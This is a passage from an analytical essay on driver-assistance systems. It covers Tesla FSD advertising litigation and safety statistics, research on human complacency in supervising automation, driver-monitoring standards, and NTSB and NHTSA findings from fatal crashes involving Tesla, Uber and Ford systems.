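Lawsuits over the advertising have put little pressure on Tesla so far. One plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 for driving packages in early 2017 and says the company's promises misled him. In August 2025 a federal judge let thousands of Californians sue together over the hardware claim. Tesla has no independent dealers and runs no television commercials, so the judge inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read about it on the company's website.

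Three appeals court judges threw out that order on October 16, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges held that the buyers could not show they had all seen the claim. They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

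If they fail, each buyer will have to sue alone, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the $8,000 at stake. Most would presumably give up, so the seller's share of harm, f, would stay low even if the advertising was false. Investors also sued over Tesla's self-driving claims, but in December 2025 the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, finding that they had not identified a false statement they could sue over (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*).

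### Is FSD several times safer than a human driver?

Tesla also promotes FSD as a safety feature. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. After revising its method that November, the company claimed seven times fewer major collisions. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten considered the statistics misleading marketing.

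The tenfold figure came from comparing different kinds of crash. Tesla counted its own cars' crashes if an airbag went off, but other cars' crashes if a vehicle was towed away, which often happens after milder collisions. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell from about ten times to about three.

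Tesla was also comparing new cars with old ones. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and most manufacturers have added features such as automatic emergency braking in recent years. The engineering professor Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, shows how much this matters using Tesla's own figures from November 2025, which for highways were:

| Car and driver | Miles per major collision |
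|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 1.5 million |
| Tesla driven by a person, with active safety features | 5 million |
| Tesla with FSD on | 8.9 million |

FSD looks 5.9 times safer than the average vehicle, but a Tesla driven by a person already looks 3.3 times safer than average. FSD therefore looks only 1.8 times safer than a person driving a Tesla. Comparing Teslas with each other also avoids the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by whether a vehicle was towed.

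Even the 1.8 may be too high. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they are likely to prefer easier roads and good weather. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30. A very severe crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might find FSD safer than manual driving or more dangerous. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the problem is what Tesla counts and what it compares. The sample is already large. By February 2026 Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

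Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. In its published notes, it acknowledges the age of the average American vehicle and defends the five-second window as the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. Tesla has also produced a better comparison for European regulators. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the same safety features, and shows 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD on. This accounts for the difference in vehicle age, but drivers still choose where to use FSD, and the figure counts emergency braking rather than crashes.

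All these figures measure FSD with a driver supervising it, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform alone. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 500,000 miles, and drivers prevent nine in ten of those crashes. The supervised record would then be one crash per 5 million miles, close to what Tesla reports. Musk nevertheless told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let drivers text at the wheel. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed this.

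Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars, and seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. This is weaker evidence than the statistical criticism, because Reuters didn't see the videos and people whose job includes reviewing failures can't easily tell how rare those failures are.

No federal agency has publicly ruled on the claims. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, and the commission declined to comment. In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report how many miles their systems drive. Without those figures, the agency can't convert its crash counts into a rate to compare with Tesla's.

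### Marketing rules outside the United States

Tesla also gave its safety statistics to Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The Dutch regulator told Reuters it had relied on its own tests instead. In April 2026 it approved a version of FSD more restrictive than the American one, and stressed that a car using it "is not self-driving".

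That October, while seeking approval in other European countries, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the American site kept the old name. European regulators have to approve such a system before a company can sell it, so a name they dislike may keep the company out of a whole market. California, by contrast, could act only after Tesla had used its names for years.

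In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance with terms like "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". A few weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. In September 2025, the ministry proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems that would apply from 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to use certain protected terms for a vehicle that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving, or to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

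A ban on specific words would have prohibited "Full Self-Driving" but not GM's commercials, which showed the product's appeal without claiming that the car drove itself. The British offence of causing confusion could in principle apply to pictures as well as words, but GM would have a reasonable defence because Super Cruise does let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

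## Why do people supervise a mostly reliable system badly?

Honest marketing alone would not make drivers good supervisors. A driver who knows that a Level 2 car needs watching still has to watch it, sometimes for hours when nothing goes wrong. People do this badly, and psychologists were studying the problem long before carmakers sold driver assistance.

### Vigilance and over-reliance

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes why people struggle to oversee automated factories and aircraft. It reports no new experiment, but cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing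 what they are.

Operators who only watch also get worse at taking over, because their skills fade and they lose track of what the machinery is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver looking up from a phone may have two seconds. The automation handles everything routine, so the person takes over when something is wrong and the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful systems may need the most operator training because they so rarely give anyone practice, yet carmakers sell their automated systems to the general public.

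Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested over-reliance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did some tasks by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

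When people had nothing to do but monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the sessions lasted only half an hour. It suggests that people neglect monitoring partly because they have something else to do, as a driver with a phone does. The experiment also found that constant reliability, rather than high reliability, caused poor monitoring. It is good evidence that people over-rely on automation, but weaker evidence that they watch less carefully as a system improves.

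A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts, including pilots, as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

### How a better system can be more dangerous

Suppose a car's driving system fails once every 1,000 miles, and the driver, who is supposed to take over, misses 1% of those failures. The car then has one uncorrected failure per 100,000 miles. Engineers make the system ten times more reliable, so it fails only once every 10,000 miles. But the driver relaxes and now misses 20% of the failures, so the improved car has one uncorrected failure per 50,000 miles and is twice as dangerous as before.

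This happens because the example assumes that the driver's miss rate rises twentyfold while the system's failure rate falls only tenfold. If the driver missed 10% of rescues in the improved car, the two cars would be equally safe. At 5%, the improved car would be twice as safe as the original.

A driver can't miss more than 100% of rescues, so a system that keeps improving must eventually become safer than the original. Extending the example with more invented figures gives:

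| System needs rescue every | Driver misses | One unrescued failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 80% | 125,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 100% | 1,000,000 miles |

If real drivers behave like this, the most dangerous product is one that is good but not yet very good. That would be a reason to skip the supervised stage, as Google did when it abandoned a highway assistant. But the second car is also easier to sell than the first. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to take over from the first car about once a month and from the second about once a year, so the second would feel much safer to its owner.

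### What drivers do on real roads

Road studies record where drivers look and what they do with their hands, so they can show whether attention falls when the system is on. They don't record how many times drivers fail to step in when the system makes a mistake, which is the figure needed to fill in the table.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Alberto Morando and colleagues analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary highway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers took longer glances away from the road and made fewer driving-related glances away from the road ahead. When they looked off the road, they most often looked down or at the central screen. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances to those two areas lasted over two seconds, compared with 4% when it was off. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics recommend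 that glances away last no more than two seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers about 205 feet.

However, Morando, Victor and Dozza found in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* that automation made little difference to how drivers divided their gaze between the road and other things.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 people Volvos with a partial automation system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks each. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway time drivers spent on distractions that used their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

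| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% | 1.0 |
| After one update | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% | 0.6 |
| After both updates | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% | 7.9 |

Drivers in the first two groups were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. A carmaker that tested its system on new users for two weeks could honestly conclude that it made them more careful. But the later results are based on little driving, because these groups barely used Pilot Assist in those weeks. The middle group's 25% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and roughly nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities account for nearly all of that figure.

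The third group, whose figures rest on far more driving, was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that these drivers came to trust the system sooner because they drove a lot on roads where it works well. The researchers had also stressed the system's limitations when training the earlier groups, but its benefits when training this one. If that difference mattered, what a company tells its customers may change how they drive, but the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the new software or the extra highway driving.

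### Learning to satisfy the alarm

At the time of the next study, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it sensed no force for a while, it flashed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

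*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers got 3,786 warnings that did not go past the first stage, or one every 3.2 miles. About half came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because a resting hand may not apply enough force to register. But some drivers silenced warnings with a knee.

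The drivers soon learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings rose by 26% per mile, while those that escalated further fell by 64%. In the seconds around the warnings, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and had both hands off the wheel for much more of the time, so the fall in escalations did not mean they had become more attentive. Nudging the wheel on request, like clicking an approval prompt, shows only that a person has responded. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers who learn that attention means nudging the wheel will do just that.

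The warnings also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56% of the time during it.

Lockouts may have worked better. Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times, nine in the first week and one in the last. One person accounted for 12 of the 16, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it suggests that a few people respond only to losing the feature. Mueller and colleagues watched only the periods around warnings, so they could not say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip.

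### Cameras and what testers demand of them

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes gives more direct evidence of attention than a torque sensor, but the carmaker still has to decide what counts as looking away. After the two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, the NTSB examined how Ford had made that decision. The system gave its first alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a brief glance at the road could reset the clock. A driver who kept looking down for four and a half seconds and then up for half a second could watch the road a tenth of the time and never get an alert.

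NTSB investigators also put a driver in the same model of car with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When the driver looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has stricter rules for cars that want its top rating. As of October 2025, a car has to:

- issue an alert when the driver looks away for more than three seconds
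- detect repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds in any thirty, with the clock resetting only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds
- detect phone use, including a phone held at the top of the steering wheel.

IIHS's requirements focus more on what happens after the driver stops paying attention. For a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands. It must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within ten seconds, and add a third or begin slowing the car within twenty. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must start slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive. At 70 mph, a car travels about two-thirds of a mile in 35 seconds, so these rules limit long lapses much better than short ones.

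IIHS tested 14 partial driving automation systems and rated none of them good. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) lists one Lexus system as acceptable, one GM and one Nissan system as marginal, and the other 11 as poor. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-monitoring camera at all. Ford's two systems scored best for driver monitoring, although they used the approach that the NTSB later criticised.

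These are the latest results on IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* page as of January 2026, but they are old. The Tesla software dates from 2023, before a recall that changed its alerts. Newer systems may do better or worse.

The poor scores don't seem to be due to a lack of technology. Lexus's better system sounded an alert after four seconds and started to slow the car after 16, while seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. IIHS thought software updates could fix some problems. A company might still hold back for fear of annoying its customers, but Mueller and colleagues report that many regular users find attention reminders only mildly annoying and dislike lockouts much more.

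Ratings affect only companies that care about them. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States has no equivalent standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International, which showed little interest. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road, and that detects distraction even when a phone is in the driver's line of sight.

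### Giving the driver something to do

Driver monitoring is meant to restore attention that the car's design has made easy to lose. Carmakers could instead have the driver do more of the driving. Bainbridge argued that only someone who is actually controlling a process can take it over well, and suggested that operators run it by hand for part of each shift.

Shared steering applies this idea to cars. The system helps keep the car in its lane, and the driver can steer without switching it off. IIHS favours this because a driver who is physically involved is less likely to stop paying attention. In its tests, only GM's system and Tesla's two turned off lane centring when the driver steered, which teaches drivers not to steer while the system is on.

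Shared steering alone is probably not enough to keep drivers attentive. Volvo told Reagan and colleagues that its updates let drivers steer more before the system cut out, in order to keep them involved. Yet the group that drove after both updates was the most distracted of the three. Those drivers also differed in training and mileage, so the updates may have helped, but not enough to offset those differences. IIHS rated Volvo's shared steering good and its driver monitoring poor.

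A more modest design swaps the roles. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the car monitors for mistakes. The car may still fail to detect a hazard, but its monitoring won't get worse after half an hour, as a person's can.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Automatic emergency braking and similar front-crash prevention systems halve front-to-rear collisions, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. IIHS's Jessica Jermakian told Motor1 in June 2026, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology", referring to partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The insurers behind IIHS would save money if these features reduced claims, so the institute has little reason to overlook a benefit.

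Failing to find a benefit from partial automation doesn't prove there is none. Any benefit is hard to isolate because cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, and people use the automation mostly on highways, which already have the lowest fatal crash rates. No federal rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on in a crash, so researchers often can't tell. The same problems make it hard to show that partial automation causes crashes. The studies of distraction suggest how it could, but a distracted driver may still be safer when the car is steering.

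The best argument for the manufacturers is that people driving manually aren't always attentive either. The Volvo drivers were distracted for 10–19% of the time when driving manually, and a car that stays in its lane while somebody reaches for a drink could prevent a crash. Reagan and colleagues also cite field research in which drivers using adaptive cruise control left bigger gaps and braked more gently. Tesla's comparison of FSD with manually driven Teslas also suggests a safety benefit, although drivers chose when to switch FSD on.

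A fair test would compare partial automation with manual driving in a car that has emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, since those features already protect a distracted driver without encouraging more distraction. A carmaker could ask for volunteers, use a software update to turn off partial automation in a random half of their cars for several months, and count every crash in both groups. Because the feature would be assigned at random, drivers' preference for using it on easy roads wouldn't bias the comparison. Tesla has more than a million FSD customers, which is probably enough for such a trial.

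## What did investigators find in the crashes?

Studies of ordinary driving show that people pay less attention when a car steers itself, but such studies rarely capture a serious crash. After a crash, investigators can often determine where the driver was looking, what the car detected and which warnings it gave. In each of five well-documented crashes between 2016 and 2024, a person who was meant to be supervising an automated car failed to act in time.

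### Williston, 2016

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Neither Tesla nor any other carmaker that NHTSA asked had designed its emergency braking to recognise crossing traffic.

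Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He may have held it for somewhat longer, since Mueller and colleagues later found that a Tesla could fail to detect a hand resting on the wheel. He got seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which progressed to a chime. He always responded before the second chime, which was enough to keep Autopilot running. At one point, nearly six minutes passed between warnings without the car detecting his hands.

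According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot's steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions, and the driver had spent much of the trip on a two-lane road with no central divider. The car's software already classified roads and held Autopilot closer to the speed limit on less suitable ones, but it let him use Autopilot on both roads.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to over-reliance on the automation. It also said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and ignore the manufacturer's guidance. Investigators could not establish what had distracted him.

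Eight months earlier, NHTSA had closed its own inquiry into 43,781 Teslas. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. Both agencies could be right, because the NTSB was criticising the design itself.

In September 2016, Tesla changed its warnings through a software update to all its cars. Above 45 mph on suitable roads, the first warning came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, instead of up to five. Drivers who received three alerts lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. But Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

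### Mountain View, 2018

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and into the wedge of road between the main lanes and an exit. It sped up towards its set speed and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and a game was running on his phone. He had told his family that Autopilot steered towards that same barrier, so knowing about the flaw had not been enough to keep him watching the road.

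In its 2020 report, the NTSB blamed the crash on Autopilot's steering and Huang's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's weak driver monitoring had contributed. A damaged crash cushion, which the state had not repaired, made the impact worse.

Within days of the crash, Tesla said publicly that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive and had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds. Both claims were accurate, but the warnings came well before the final approach. Tesla settled the family's lawsuit in 2024, just before trial.

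After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of detecting driver inattention. In 2020, the agency's chairman said only Tesla had not replied. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot had driven under a crossing truck at Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver had died in much the same way as the driver at Williston. Tesla told investigators in that case that limits on where a system may operate did not apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. The SAE standard does leave that decision to the driver, but the driver may not know the system's limits.

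### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a prototype self-driving car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the technology to eventually work without a driver, but during testing it paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her previous movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

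The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, it was too late to avoid the crash, and Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to make an impact less severe.

The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Uber was concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

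All this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. In late 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so no colleague was there to object. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

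### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, had two of the safeguards that the NTSB had recommended to other carmakers after Williston. Its hands-free mode worked only on highways that Ford had mapped and approved, and a camera tracked the driver's gaze. The NTSB had not sent Ford those recommendations because Ford sold no Level 2 cars at the time.

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the centre lane. Some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and the Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to it for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already swerved around it.

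The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB recovered this record of his gaze in the last five seconds:

| Order | Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central screen | 1.4 |
| 2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 3 | Central screen | 1.6 |
| 4 | Road | 0.4 |
| 5 | Central screen | 1.0 |
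| 6 | Road | 0.2 |

The driver glanced at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance reset Ford's five-second alert timer, so he got no further warning, and the monitoring software classified him as attentive. None of his glances at the screen lasted longer than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend. But he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, which a limit on total time looking away could have caught.

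The car was also unlikely to stop by itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for vehicles the sensors had never detected moving. Ford explained that at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual said the feature was not a crash-avoidance system but didn't mention this limit.

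At that speed, emergency braking could in principle respond to a stationary car, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach the confidence needed to respond in such conditions at night. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the Ford or in the car involved in the second crash, eight days later.

That crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. A Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit the second car at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both men died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19, around twice the legal limit. A photograph from the car's camera two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, but the software recorded, with high confidence, that she was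 watching the road.

Ford offered a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set the feature to allow 20 mph above the limit, or 65 mph in this work zone. At the 45 mph limit, an attentive driver would have had about eight seconds to see the stopped cars, compared with five at her speed. The car's emergency braking would also have been more likely to help.

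In both crashes, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due partly to over-reliance on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, it also cited the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it also cited the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise. In letters sent after the investigation, the NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter speed limits in new cars (NTSB, 2026).

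Investigators also blamed the lack of federal guidance. The Department of Transportation's automated vehicle policy covers only Levels 3 to 5, so each carmaker decides how fast a Level 2 system may go and which safety features must run alongside it. BlueCruise's hands-on mode worked at up to 113 mph. The NTSB called this limit "clearly excessive", although it played no part in either crash. When the agency announced its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called for stronger standards and better federal oversight (NTSB, 2026).

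### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

A single crash can't show whether a design repeatedly causes the same kind of failure. NHTSA looked for repeated failures in an investigation of about two million Teslas, which it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because it lacked enough data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

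| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Only the crashes in the first group resemble the one at Williston. In the second group, drivers may not have realised that they were now responsible for steering, and better eye tracking alone might not fix that. Some drivers in the third group were using Autopilot in conditions where Tesla recommended against it.

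NHTSA concluded that Autopilot inspired more confidence than other companies' systems, because it was easy to switch on and did more of the steering, but did too little to keep drivers engaged. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

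In 2017, NHTSA had found no defect in a system that worked as designed, but it now held that a design could be inadequate because people would predictably misuse it. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023, before the investigation closed, and acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

### Why the counts give no crash rate

NHTSA's count of 467 crashes isn't enough to judge how dangerous Autopilot is, because the summary doesn't include how many miles people drove with it on. There would be one such crash every 2.1 million miles if they drove 1 billion miles, or every 21 million if they drove 10 billion. Even with the right mileage, a comparison with other cars would have the same problems as Tesla's own safety claims.

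Fatal crashes are so rare that mileage alone may not show how safe a system is. After the Williston crash, Tesla pointed out that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles for all American vehicles. But with only one death, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, so Autopilot could have been anywhere from several times more dangerous than average to many times safer.

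Missing mileage data also undermined an official claim in Autopilot's favour. When NHTSA closed its Williston inquiry, it reported that crashes had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automatic steering. Quality Control Systems, a statistical consultancy, obtained the data through a lawsuit and published its analysis in 2019. It found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records, and that the crash rate had risen by 59% among the 5,714 that had them. Those cars may not have been typical, so the result doesn't show that automatic steering caused more crashes, but NHTSA's figure was not reliable evidence that it prevented them.

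Crash reports are also a poor way to compare carmakers, because a company that collects less information about its crashes can look safer. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems once they learn of them. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data, which was the source of 83% of its reports. The data Ford received from its cars did not include whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes.

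The data from individual cars can be incomplete too. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer failed to record the crash, and in Philadelphia it stored only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help reading the data. NHTSA had planned to consider a rule requiring cars to record such data, but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new models to record the status of their safety and crash-avoidance systems since 2022.

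In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. In 2026, it closed that recommendation as not acceptably met and replaced it with new ones. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes and to record what the automation was doing. None of the new recommendations covers mileage, so adopting them would give a more complete count of crashes but still not a crash rate per mile.

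### Did commercial pressure cause these designs?

The investigations provide good evidence that companies sold systems whose safeguards did not match their autonomy. Tesla's manual shows that the company knew which roads were unsuitable for Autopilot. Its cars could already classify roads, and it tightened its warnings within five months of the Williston crash. Tesla would therefore struggle to argue that it hadn't known the limits or couldn't have done more to enforce them.

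The investigations reveal much less about why companies made these choices. Because the NTSB doesn't assign blame, it has little need to ask whether a manager rejected a safeguard to protect sales. It also can't investigate crashes that automation prevented, so a collection of its investigations will make any system look worse than a complete record would.

Many of the choices also have a plausible engineering explanation. Uber and Ford both limited automatic braking because of false alarms. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a crash and also annoys customers, so a company would want to reduce it for either reason. Commercial motives are easier to infer where a choice has no obvious safety benefit. Ford let drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on, and let them cruise far above the speed limit. These options probably made the car more appealing to some buyers, though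 Ford may also have thought drivers should have the same freedom as in an ordinary car.

The best evidence of pressure concerns Uber, and journalists found much of it. The New York Times reported in March 2018, partly from internal documents, that Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of that year. Its cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Managers in Arizona were also preparing a demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive, who was due to visit in April.

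That November, Business Insider described two internal emails from the months before the crash. In the first, product managers asked for no more than one "bad experience", such as hard braking, per ride. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. The timing suggests that the wish for a smooth ride affected the decision, though the engineers may have been responding mainly to dangerous false alarms. Uber's move from two operators to one is also ambiguous, because it saved labour but Uber said the second person had mostly been logging data and was no longer needed for that.

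In these accounts, the pressure on Uber came mainly from its launch date and its wish to impress its chief executive. This resembles the race to market that Askell and colleagues describe. Uber also had passengers to please, because it had been carrying members of the public in its Arizona test cars since 2017. The carmakers may have had internal discussions like Uber's, but crash investigators can establish that a design was unsafe without seeing records of them. Those records are more likely to emerge through leaks or lawsuits.

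## Did recalls reduce the autonomy of cars already sold?

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can make a carmaker fix cars that people already own. A fix could reduce a system's autonomy, for example by blocking it on unsuitable roads. It could instead make the system check more strictly that the driver is watching, or make its warnings easier to notice. Tesla's recalls have corrected some driving errors and made the checks on drivers somewhat stricter, but its cars still do at least as much of the driving as before.

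### From complaint to recall

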